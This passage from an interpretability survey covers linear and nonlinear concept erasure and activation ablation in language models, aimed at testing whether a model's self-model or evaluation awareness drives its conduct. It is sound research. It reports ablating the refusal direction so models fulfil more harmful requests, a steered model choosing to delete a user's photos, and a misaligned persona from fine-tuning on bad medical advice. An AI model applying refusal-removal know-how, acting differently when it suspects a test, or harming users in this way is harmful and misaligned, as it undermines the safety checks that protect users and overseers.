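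Belrose and colleagues saw something similar in BERT, an older Google language model, when they repeated an amnesic probing experiment, which removes a property to test whether the model uses it. They erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from single layers. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. Because INLP removed so much else, it is hard to attribute any of its effects to the loss of part of speech.

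RLACE removes less of the representation than INLP but erases the concept more completely. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied RLACE to five language models' representations of whether a statement is correct. Before erasure, probes separated correct from incorrect statements with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94. RLACE reduced this to between 0.48 and 0.51, where chance is 0.5, while 32 rounds of INLP reduced it only to between 0.58 and 0.75.

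When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, LEACE was the only method to reduce a gender classifier to chance with a small edit, though RLACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, since it needs only means and covariances. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, even though profession and gender are correlated in the data.

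### Erasing a concept at every layer

A language model can represent a concept at many layers, so erasing it at one may achieve little if a later layer computes it again. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to the input of every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the erasers in order, running each layer on its edited input before fitting the eraser for the next. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited model might fail, because each edit changes the activations that reach later layers.

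In the first attempts, applying LEACE over many layers made the vectors in some models grow until the models produced no valid numbers. This can happen because LEACE is an oblique projection, which can make a vector longer. In the two-coordinate example, it turns $(-1, 1)$, with a length of 1.41, into $(0, 1.6)$. The fix was to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever the total variance would otherwise have increased. The blend still erases the concept, since both projections send $s$ to zero.

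Belrose et al. used concept scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from seven models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They compared it with removing random subspaces of the same dimension, and with SAL, a method that extends mean projection to labels with many values. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the error from guessing each token by its overall frequency alone.

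| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

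Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, but their comparison with SAL is more useful for removal tests. In LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the error by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. Both remove everything that covaries with part of speech, so more than half of SAL's effect came from how it removed the concept. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the causal effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL.

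LEACE's own figures may also be overestimates. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models predicted text worse than the frequency baseline, which requires no grammar. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use word frequency to make predictions. The random control is also weak. It removes as many dimensions as LEACE but probably makes a smaller edit, because a random subspace usually contains little of the activations' variation.

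These 2023 experiments erased part of speech, a concept involved in predicting almost every word. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower concepts, judged by the model's behavior. A self-model is narrower than part of speech, so erasing it should do less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text, but their results do not show how much less.

### Readers that the guarantee does not cover

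Nonlinear probes can recover erased concepts from real models too, much as $z$ could be reconstructed from four values in the small example. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) used LEACE to erase sycophancy, gender and safety from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They then trained a new probe with one hidden layer on the edited activations. Across the 39 model-concept combinations, the probe still beat the majority guess by about 19 percentage points on average, and it fell to chance in only 5. LEACE lowered accuracy on the paired concept that the researchers wanted to keep, such as helpfulness when erasing safety, by no more than three points in any combination.

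*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) makes the same criticism of all linear erasers and proposes a nonlinear one. The nonlinear eraser's theoretical guarantee assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. A self-model that matches good conduct 80% of the time violates that assumption.

A softmax classifier can reveal a linearly guarded concept even without a hidden layer. Suppose a concept is present when two coordinates have the same sign and absent when they have opposite signs. Both groups can then have a mean of zero, so the concept is linearly guarded. But a softmax classifier with four options, one for each combination of signs, can identify the combination and therefore the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed that this can happen with BERT. After removing gender with RLACE, they trained softmax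 classifiers with only four to eight options whose choices revealed gender almost perfectly. A language model's final step is also a softmax, over tens of thousands of tokens.

Those classifiers were adversarial, trained specifically to leak gender. When the researchers instead trained classifiers to tell two professions apart, the predictions leaked much less about gender. The later layers of a frozen model are more like the profession classifiers, since no one trained them to decode edited activations, but they could still use a nonlinear representation of the concept that existed before the edit. Belrose and colleagues argue that networks mostly represent features linearly, in which case little nonlinear information about the concept would remain, but the large leak that Avitan and colleagues measured is some reason to doubt this.

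The nonlinear information that LEACE leaves behind matters most when a removal test finds no effect. If a model behaves just as well after LEACE has linearly erased its self-model, the later layers may still be using what remains. Leftover information cannot explain a decline in the model's conduct, but damage to the conduct coordinate can.

Partial removal is even weaker. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested an edit that shrinks a concept's coordinates without setting them to zero. A newly trained linear probe was as accurate after the edit as before, at 89.3% on average, because it could scale the coordinates back up. The paper also tested LEACE with new probes on examples that neither the eraser nor the probes had seen, and described the result as "reduced held-out linear accessibility, not absence of semantic information".

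Held-out examples are necessary because LEACE's guarantee applies exactly only to the data used to fit it. An error in $s$ weakens the guarantee on new data because the eraser then removes a slightly wrong direction. A poor estimate of $\Sigma$ only makes the edit larger than necessary, since $Ps = 0$ even if $\Sigma$ is replaced with the covariance of some other set of texts. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore estimate the concept's covariance from 1,000 labeled examples and $\Sigma$ from 50,000 general ones, which need no labels.

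A thousand examples may be a small sample for a space with thousands of dimensions. If whitened activations had 4,096 equally important dimensions and the label could be read perfectly from them, the direction estimated from 1,000 examples would have a cosine of only about 0.44 with the true one. With 50,000 examples, the cosine would be about 0.96. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes the direction easier to estimate. But the 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used to find their evaluation-awareness direction would be a very small sample for LEACE.

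More data does not help if the label is wrong. For example, LEACE fitted on Devbunova's benchmark questions and user chats would make the mean representations of the two groups exactly equal, but mostly by removing information about benchmark format.

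## Erasing a concept that is correlated with good conduct

A linear eraser cannot remove the self-model without changing a correlated readout of good conduct. If a model behaves well more often when it represents itself as an assistant, the readout has a higher average with that self-representation than without it. Linear guardedness requires the eraser to make these two averages equal.

In the two-coordinate example, where the self-model label $z$ and the conduct label $y$ agree 80% of the time, LEACE changed the conduct coordinate from $y$ to $y-0.6z$. Other erasure methods distribute this damage differently, and some avoid it by using a weaker kind of erasure.

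### SPLINCE preserves the average by stretching

Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE (SPLICE in some versions of their paper) to protect a second label during erasure. It must satisfy two constraints:

$$P\,\text{Cov}(x,z) = 0, \qquad P\,\text{Cov}(x,y) = \text{Cov}(x,y)$$

SPLINCE uses the matrix that changes the activations least on average while satisfying two conditions. The first is LEACE's condition for guarding $z$. The second is that the covariance between the activations and the conduct label is unchanged.

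With one binary label to erase ($z$) and one to preserve ($y$), SPLINCE has a solution as long as the vectors $s_z = \text{Cov}(x,z)$ and $s_y = \text{Cov}(x,y)$ are not parallel, because no matrix can send the same vector both to zero and to itself. With more labels, the spans of the two sets of covariance vectors must not share any direction. SPLINCE therefore has no solution if a model has merged its self-model and its conduct into a single direction, as the toy networks did when they ran out of capacity.

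For activations with a mean of zero, the solution has the form

$$Px = x - s_z\,(b\cdot x), \qquad b\cdot s_z = 1, \qquad b\cdot s_y = 0$$

The difference from LEACE lies in $b\cdot x$, the estimate of how strongly the self-model is present. SPLINCE has to use an estimate that doesn't covary with conduct, which in the example is $(z-0.6y)/0.64$. The conduct coordinate becomes

$$y - 0.6\cdot\frac{z-0.6y}{0.64} = \frac{y-0.6z}{0.64}$$

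| Self-model $z$ | Conduct $y$ | Share of prompts | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 40% | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 10% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 10% | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 40% | −0.4 | −0.625 |

SPLINCE restores the coordinate's covariance with $y$ to 1, because $0.8\times0.625 + 0.2\times2.5 = 1$, but it does so only by scaling up the values LEACE left. Large values on the rare prompts make up for small values on the common ones, and no prompt keeps its original value of 1 or −1. With a refusal threshold of 0.5, the model lost 80% of its refusals after LEACE but now refuses as before. With a threshold of 0.7, it would still lose the same 80%. The average squared change in the activations rises from 1.36 with LEACE to 2.13 with SPLINCE.

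The distortion grows with the correlation. If the two labels have correlation $\rho$, the conduct coordinate has size $1/(1+\rho)$ where the labels agree and $1/(1-\rho)$ where they disagree. At $\rho = 0.9$, these sizes are 0.53 and 10, and later layers have probably never received a conduct signal ten times its normal strength.

Holstege and colleagues showed this kind of stretching by applying SPLINCE to the raw pixels of face photographs. They erased whether a person was smiling and preserved whether the person wore glasses, in a sample where the two labels matched 90% of the time. In the two rare combinations, the edit on average heavily darkened the glasses of people who weren't smiling and lightened the area around the eyes of smiling people without glasses.

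The method can also protect a chosen direction instead of a covariance, such as a known refusal direction $w$. This keeps the vector $w$ fixed, but the refusal score that later layers use can still change. After the edit, that score is $w\cdot x - (w\cdot s_z)(b\cdot x)$. It stays the same on every prompt only if $w\cdot s_z = 0$, which means that the refusal score did not covary with the self-model before the edit.

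### The choice matters only if later layers stay frozen

SPLINCE recovers no linear information about conduct that LEACE destroys. The two projections have the same kernel (the set of vectors they send to zero), so the theorem about retrained classifiers applies to them. Holstege and colleagues prove the theorem by noting that if one projection makes two activations identical, their difference lies in the kernel, so the other projection makes them identical too. An invertible linear map therefore connects the two sets of outputs. Any linear classifier for one set has a counterpart for the other that makes the same predictions, and if the best classifier is unique, refitting on either set leads to the same predictions.

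In the example, the map only changes the scale, which a new classifier can undo but frozen layers cannot. The choice also matters if training penalizes large weights, because the penalty discourages a classifier from amplifying a faint signal.

Holstege and colleagues tested this with BERT on short biographies, erasing gender while preserving information about whether the person was a professor. When the two labels matched in 90% of the biographies, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the professor label, compared with 8% in the two-coordinate example at the same level of agreement. SAL, which projects orthogonally, kept 0.1%, and SPLINCE kept 100%. With a regularized classifier, SPLINCE's advantage in accuracy grew as the association between the labels became stronger. When the regularization penalty was very small, the difference between the methods disappeared, as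 the theorem predicts.

Their language-model experiment is closer to a removal test because they retrained nothing. They gave three Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for plumber and low for nurse, and a factual score, which is high for waiter and low for waitress. The researchers edited the last layer to erase the stereotype score and protect the factual one. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" are multiplied when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

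| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| | SAL | 0.84 | 4.81 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

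All three edits nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE left factual influence highest. Holstege and colleagues wanted a less biased model, so an increase in factual influence was not a problem for them. A removal test, however, should leave the protected behavior unchanged. By that standard, LEACE did better in both Llama 2 models, where SPLINCE raised factual influence by more than half, and SPLINCE did better only in Llama 3.

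The overshoot can grow when the edit covers more layers. In Llama 2 7B, editing the last nine layers with SPLINCE raised the factual figure to 78.17, compared with 26.12 for LEACE and 15.71 for the unedited model. Editing only the last five layers gave 15.09, almost the original value, so the trend isn't steady.

In another test, the models had to work out which of two people a pronoun referred to, and the researchers erased information about whether the sentence matched a gender stereotype. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of the three models. But Llama 2 7B became less accurate as SPLINCE was applied to more layers, perhaps because it was preserving covariances with 40 professions at once. The researchers say that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps. These limitations matter for a self-model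 because researchers would usually want to erase it from many layers, including the middle ones.

### Why global erasure creates a new dependence

After LEACE or SPLINCE, the conduct coordinate depends on the self-model in a new way. Before erasure, it was 1 for every request the model should refuse. After LEACE, it is 0.4 for these requests when the model represents itself as an assistant and 1.6 when it doesn't. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that every global linear eraser has this problem if the two labels are associated and a linear conduct signal remains after erasure.

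The proof takes a few lines. Measure the association by

$$\beta = P(y=+1 \mid z=+1) - P(y=+1 \mid z=-1)$$

which is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ in the example. Now take any linear score of the erased activations, and suppose that its average depends only on conduct. It is $g_+$ when $y=+1$ and $g_-$ when $y=-1$, whatever the value of $z$. The score's average over all prompts with a given $z$ is then

$$g_- + P(y=+1\mid z)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

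The averages for $z=+1$ and $z=-1$ therefore differ by $\beta\,(g_+ - g_-)$. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ is not zero, $g_+$ must equal $g_-$, so the score's average no longer distinguishes good conduct from bad.

A useful linear conduct score must therefore contain some information about the self-model among prompts with the same conduct label. This applies to SPLINCE because it satisfies the global condition and is designed to keep the conduct signal.

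He and colleagues also derived the approximate size of the damage. Suppose that a score separates good and bad conduct by $\Delta$ whether or not the self-model is present, and that erasure only shifts the prompts with the self-model relative to those without it. The separation between the two common combinations then shrinks to $(1-\beta)\Delta$, while the separation between the two rare ones grows to $(1+\beta)\Delta$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 2, and LEACE leaves separations of $0.4-(-0.4) = 0.8$ and $1.6-(-1.6) = 3.2$, as the formula predicts. Since $\beta$ and $\Delta$ can be measured on the unedited model, researchers could use the formula before erasing a self-model globally to estimate how much the erasure would weaken a linear conduct signal.

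Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the damage by erasing one concept with LEACE, fitting a new probe for another, and calculating what share of that probe's advantage over a constant guess is lost. With squared error, the share is 36% in the two-coordinate example. They also trained a transformation that disentangles the two concepts before erasure, which raised accuracy on the worst-served group by about 22 points on average. Such a transformation is harder to use in a removal test because the language model's frozen layers would have to process the transformed activations.

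### Erasing within each kind of conduct

The theorem allows an eraser to leave conduct alone if it gives up global guardedness. He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which removes only what the activations reveal about $z$ among examples with the same $y$. It relies on a decomposition of the covariance that LEACE removes. In the example,

$$\text{Cov}(x,z) = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.64\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.36\\0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

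The first vector on the right is the average covariance with $z$ among prompts with the same conduct label. The second arises only because prompts with different conduct labels also tend to have different self-model labels. LEACE removes the sum, which tilts toward conduct. TC-LEACE computes the covariance with $z$ separately for $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ and removes those directions, of which there are at most two. Here both point along $(1,0)$, and the result is

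$$(z,\ y) \;\mapsto\; (0.6y,\ y)$$

The eraser leaves conduct unchanged, and its average squared change to the activations is 0.64, less than half of LEACE's. The researchers need conduct labels only to fit the eraser, because it then applies the same matrix to every activation.

After TC-LEACE, the self-model coordinate is $0.6y$, the best linear guess of $z$ from conduct, so a later layer that reads it still receives a faint self-model signal whenever the model should refuse the request. Protecting conduct in this way can therefore hide the effect that a removal test is meant to detect.

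He and colleagues tested the method on images. In 19,237 chest X-rays, they erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube and kept information about whether the image showed a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat with a tube. The association between the two was stronger than in the example, with $\beta \approx 0.77$. The table gives AUROC for probes trained after each edit.

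| What the probe detects | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, stronger attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. The damage formula predicted that comparisons between patients with and without a tube would account for 0.146 of LEACE's loss, and the measured figure was 0.128. Treated cases were easier for the linear probe to detect than untreated ones before LEACE, but harder afterward. In the example, LEACE similarly weakens refusal most on prompts where the self-model is present.

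Since these probes were new, the kernel theorem rules out a difference in scale alone as the reason TC-LEACE did better, so it must have removed different directions. Neither eraser protected well against the stronger attack, which used a neural network when that worked better than a linear probe.

TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends on a strong association between the attributes. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the between-group loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs. In the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, and over all pairs the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

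The theorem applies to any vectors with two associated binary labels, so it covers a language model's activations as well as images. The size of TC-LEACE's benefit has to be measured, and the X-ray result is only weak evidence of how much it would help with a self-model.

### Stronger erasure costs more

After LEACE, a threshold at zero still recovers $y$ on every prompt in the example. This is possible only because LEACE leaves nonlinear information about $z$ in the coordinate. An eraser that made the activations fully independent of $z$ would have to remove more of the conduct signal.

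Any guess of $y$ that is independent of $z$ must be $+1$ with the same frequency $q$ whether $z=+1$ or $z=-1$. But $y$ is $+1$ on 80% of prompts with $z=+1$ and on 20% of those with $z=-1$, so the guess is wrong at least $|0.8-q|$ of the time in the first group and $|q-0.2|$ in the second. These error rates average to at least 30%, so even the best possible eraser would leave a conduct signal that is right at most 70% of the time.

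Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, give a general limit on how much information can survive. If the erased activation $r$ contains no information about $z$, then

$$I(r;x) \le H(x\mid z)$$

Here $I(r;x)$ is the information that $r$ retains about the original activation, and $H(x\mid z)$ is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once $z$ is known. The bound holds because $r$ depends on $z$ only through $x$. The information $r$ gives about $x$ therefore equals the information it gives about $z$, which is zero, plus the information it gives about $x$ when $z$ is already known, which is at most $H(x\mid z)$.

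In the example, the limit $H(x\mid z)$ is 0.72 bits. Conduct alone carries 1 bit, so perfect erasure must lose at least 0.28 bits of information about conduct. If the labels were independent, the limit would be 1 bit, enough to keep all of that information.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a finite set of possible activations, each of which occurs with only one value of the concept. They show how to reach the limit when the activations for one value can be paired with equally common activations for the other. In the example, this means pairing $(1,1)$ with $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$ with $(-1,1)$, so that $r$ records only whether the two labels agree. That eraser is optimal by their measure, since it retains 0.72 bits about $x$ and none about $z$. But it retains nothing about $y$, because agreement is equally common for good and bad conduct.

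The nonlinear eraser of Simai and colleagues aims for full independence in practice. An encoder compresses each activation into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept label. Training minimizes reconstruction error and penalizes statistical dependence between the code and the label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

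The researchers simulated erasing a concept that is entangled with information worth keeping. Their artificial activations encoded three numbers and a concept with four values, and they varied how strongly the concept depended on the first number. At every level of dependence, a neural probe could not predict the concept from the eraser's output better than chance, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first number became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew, though most of it survived at low and moderate levels. The eraser thus mainly removed information that would have revealed the concept.

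With real representations, the method seems to preserve more of the other information than earlier nonlinear erasers do. On BERT representations of biographies, it reduced a gender probe's accuracy to about 56%, close to chance, while a profession probe still reached about 74%. With Obliviator, the previous best method, the profession probe reached about 61% at the same level of gender erasure, even when Obliviator had access to the profession labels.

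Using the edit inside a running language model is much harder. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones, the perplexity of its text (lower is more fluent) rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the concept did similar harm, so the damage came from imperfect reconstruction, not the loss of the concept. A larger code trained on more token positions brought the perplexity down to 10.9. The team got fluent text by adding only the difference between two decoded versions to the original activation, but this is steering rather than removal, because the original activation stays in place. A removal test with the decoded activations would mostly measure reconstruction error.

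### Fitting the eraser on data without the correlation

The simplest remedy is to fit the eraser on prompts where self-reference and good conduct vary independently. If the two labels in the example agree half the time, then $\text{Cov}(x,z) = (1,0)$, the coordinates are uncorrelated, and LEACE returns $(0,y)$. On ordinary prompts, the same matrix deletes the self-model coordinate and leaves the conduct coordinate unchanged.

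Deletion does not preserve $z$ on ordinary prompts, but this is acceptable for a removal test. After deletion, the only information about the self-model available to later layers is what can be inferred from conduct.

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ should also come from the balanced prompts. Estimating it from a large set of ordinary text usually makes LEACE more precise, but here it would reintroduce the correlation. The eraser would then return $(0.6y, y)$, as TC-LEACE does, replacing the self-model coordinate with a value computed from the conduct coordinate.

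Researchers can balance existing data by discarding some of it. In the example, the 1,000 prompts include 400 of each common combination and 100 of each rare one, so keeping 100 of each combination leaves 400 prompts. Holstege and colleagues built their test sets in a similar way, keeping 950 of 1,111 profession prompts so that the stereotype and factual scores were uncorrelated. If there are too few prompts with the rare combinations, researchers can write more.

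Balancing the data may not be enough, because a model might represent being an assistant along one direction when it refuses and along another when it helps. He and colleagues show that in that case LEACE, which removes only one direction for a two-valued label, leaves linear information about the self-model within at least one kind of conduct, even if the labels are independent. Fitting TC-LEACE on the balanced data would remove both directions.

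That requires enough examples of every combination. In the X-ray study, only about 100 training images showed a tube but no pneumothorax, and the vectors had 768 dimensions. Among new patients without a pneumothorax, a linear probe detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE (AUROC 0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same images they later released, the AUROC was 0.502 after TC-LEACE and 0.564 after LEACE. TC-LEACE had the right target, but there was too little data to estimate it well for new patients. A language model's activations often have several thousand dimensions, so a few dozen handwritten stories about criminal AIs would probably be too few.

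Admitting to being an AI and correctly describing one's own training are both forms of honesty, but a model can hardly do either without representing that it is an AI or that it was trained. For conduct of this kind, the cell for good conduct without the concept is empty, so no sampling scheme can fill all four cells.

Balanced text can also leave the model's internal states correlated, because the labels describe the prompt rather than what the model represents. A prompt labeled "human" may not turn off the self-model, since Gemma kept some assistant features active while playing human characters. A harmful answer labeled "assistant" may come after a persona jailbreak has moved the model away from the assistant persona.

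If the model computes its conduct from its self-model, the two will stay correlated however carefully researchers choose the prompts, because rewriting a prompt will change both or neither. An eraser fitted on such data will still damage the conduct signal directly, so researchers cannot tell from the damage whether later layers also depended on the self-model.

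## Ablating directions and neurons in a running model

Ablation removes one chosen component from a running model, whether or not other components carry the same information. Its aim is narrower than that of concept erasure, which tries to make a label unpredictable from the model's activations. Researchers have to decide what to remove, what to replace it with, and at which layers. A poor choice can weaken good behavior that never depended on the self-model, or leave the self-model working when it appears to be gone.

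### What to remove

Ablating a direction deletes whatever any part of the model writes along it, while ablating a neuron deletes only that neuron's output, in every direction. Ablating a direction can therefore remove a representation that hundreds of neurons build together, but it also removes anything else that overlaps with that direction. A neuron's output vector is part of the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on which examples a researcher picked. But one neuron often has several functions, and ablating it removes them all.

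Ablating a single direction may also not be enough, because a model can hold the same information along other directions. Ablating a whole subspace removes more of these copies, but a subspace has more small overlaps with everything else the model represents.

The description attached to a sparse autoencoder feature can be a poor guide to what the feature represents, even though it makes the feature look more precise. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, searched three open-weight models for features that represent pain. They made 15 comparisons between sentences about pain and matched controls, and kept the 110 features that stood out in at least three. None reliably tracked pain. Most responded to someone expressing an emotion, to negative content in general, or to injury and escape. Of seven features with "pain" in their labels, only one responded at all, in one or two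 comparisons.

The models nevertheless completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "Pain", so they contained the information. A researcher who ablated the features labeled "pain" would have removed almost none of that information, and might have concluded that the models don't use it.

### What to put in its place

Zero is an unusual value for many neurons, so setting them to zero is not a neutral change. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.0 on ordinary text and 2.3 when the model classifies its input as a likely test. Setting the activation to zero shifts it by about 2 everywhere, roughly seven times the 0.3 difference the researcher wants to remove. Setting it to 2.0 removes the difference and leaves the average on ordinary text unchanged. Both replacements also stop the neuron from varying for any other reason.

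Ablating a direction raises the same problem, because the standard formula measures an activation's component from the origin. Dang and Ngo (2026) studied this in *Centered Ablation* by ablating the refusal direction at the last layer of eight chat models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Activations at that layer share a large common component, so they all lie far from the origin.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions the average activation is $(10, 0)$ for ordinary requests and $(8, 4)$ for harmful ones. The difference is $(-2, 4)$, or $(-0.447, 0.894)$ at unit length. The ordinary activation has a component of −4.47 along this direction. Ablation subtracts that component, which moves the activation to $(8, 4)$ and makes ordinary requests look harmful. The harmful activation has a component of zero, so ablation doesn't change it.

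Centered ablation first removes the common component from the direction itself:

$$u_{\text{CA}} = \frac{u - (u\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu}{\|u - (u\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu\|}$$

Here $u$ is the original direction and $\hat\mu$ is the average direction of activations on ordinary requests. In the example, $u_{\text{CA}}$ is $(0, 1)$. Ablating it leaves ordinary requests at $(10, 0)$ and moves harmful ones to $(8, 0)$. The model normalizes each activation's length before choosing the next token, so ordinary and harmful requests then produce the same output.

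The last layer allows an exact account of the damage. Nothing follows it except the normalization and a multiplication that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Dang and Ngo prove that ablating $u$ there changes the scores from $\ell(h)$ to

$$\ell(h) - \sqrt d\;\kappa_u(h)\, f_u, \qquad \kappa_u(h) = \frac{h\cdot u}{\|h\|}$$

up to a positive factor that doesn't affect their order. The vector $f_u$ is a fixed list of adjustments, one for each token, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The cosine $\kappa_u(h)$ sets how strongly the adjustments apply to the activation $h$. If $u$ overlaps with the common component, this cosine is far from zero even on ordinary text, and the edit disturbs every answer. If the adjustments are larger than the normal differences between scores, the same few tokens win every time and the text collapses into repetition.

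In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine averaged −0.28 on ordinary requests with the standard direction and 0.00 with the centered one. With centering, the model fulfilled 57% of harmful requests instead of 10%, and the edit substantially rewrote 26% of ordinary answers instead of 44%. Gemma-2-9B fell into repetition on 50% of prompts under standard ablation and on 1% under centered ablation. In four models where the refusal direction overlapped little with the common component, the two methods rewrote similar numbers of ordinary answers.

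Researchers can instead keep the original direction and measure from the ordinary average, subtracting $((h-\mu)\cdot u)\,u$. In the example, this moves the harmful activation to $(10, 0)$ and leaves the ordinary average unchanged. In a few models, this method removed refusal more effectively than centered ablation. But in the three models with the largest overlap, it changed a share of ordinary answers 39 to 46 percentage points higher, because it still alters activations when the common component varies between ordinary prompts.

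To test evaluation awareness, researchers would need to set the reference point using prompts that the model does not take to be tests, and they have no reliable way to identify those prompts. The last layer is also a poor place for such a test because no later layer can use the self-model. An ablation there can change the model's output without showing whether any computation depended on the self-model. The formula does not apply to earlier layers, where an edit affects all later computation.

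Safety classifiers can give very different results for the same ablated model. Of the Gemma-2-9B outputs that had collapsed into repetition, one standard classifier labeled 1.7% harmful and another labeled 98.3% harmful, so the same ablation could appear to make the model safe or dangerous depending on the classifier. Multiple-choice scores can miss damage altogether. Dang and Ngo found that no edit changed MMLU accuracy by more than 0.7 points, although one edit substantially changed 88% of a model's ordinary answers.

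### One layer, every layer or the weights

Ablating at every layer stops later layers from computing the information again, but gives the edit many more chances to disturb something else than ablating at one. A third method changes the weights. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, researchers replace

$$W \;\leftarrow\; (I - \hat v \hat v^\top)\,W$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction to remove. The residual stream is the sum of what these matrices write, so it never acquires a component along $\hat v$. This reliably removes one fixed direction, but it misses the target at any layer where the model uses a different one. It also affects every token of every prompt, while researchers can restrict an edit of the activations to certain tokens or layers.

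Tagliabue and colleagues tried all these methods on a direction that seems related to the self-model. In 25 open-weight models, they took the difference in mean activations between sentences about pain and controls such as fear, anger and bodily sensations without pain. They then removed from it the directions that explained half the variation among the controls. In conversations, this direction responded to harm aimed at the model, such as insults and gaslighting, but not to a user's suffering. It may represent whoever speaks next rather than the model itself, since the response persisted when the researchers swapped the user and assistant roles.

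With the direction added, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B that had to press one of two buttons chose to delete the user's photos rather than turn on a lamp in 83% of trials. It did so in 8% of trials with random directions and never without steering.

The researchers ablated the pain direction by editing the weights. In separate runs, they projected it out of the activations at a single layer, in bands of layers and at all layers, both at the last token only and at every token. They also removed a subspace built from the pain vectors of several layers, with a random subspace of the same size as a control. Other runs removed the directions for fear and for negative emotion, or a random direction. Each edited model then responded to 100 conversations in which a user was hostile to it.

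In 24 of the 25 models, none of these ablations changed the responses. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes began to treat hostility as a joke. When a user told it that it thought and felt nothing, it replied, "That's a good one!" This happened in 26 of 100 conversations with both versions of the pain direction removed, and in none at baseline or with fear, negative emotion or a random direction removed.

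Tagliabue and colleagues checked whether each method had removed the direction, and some had not. Editing the weights reduced the component along it to zero at every layer, and removing the subspace reduced it almost to zero. But projecting out a different direction at each layer lowered the component they measured by only about 40%. A lack of change after that edit is only weak evidence that the direction has no effect, because much of it may remain.

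Even the successful removals are weak evidence that the direction has no role, because the unedited models showed no distress that ablation could remove. They mostly agreed with the user or recited that an AI has no feelings.

### Ablating a misaligned persona

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, after which 21.4% of its responses to general open-ended questions were misaligned. They computed the difference in mean activations between its misaligned and aligned answers and ablated that direction in one band of layers. The misalignment rate fell to 9.8%, whereas ablating a random direction left it near 22%.

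Ablating a random direction is a weak control, because a random direction carries so little of an activation that removing it hardly changes the model. As a stronger control, the researchers ablated the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code, and this did not remove the behavior either. The reduction therefore depended on the medical model's own direction, not on just any direction associated with misalignment.

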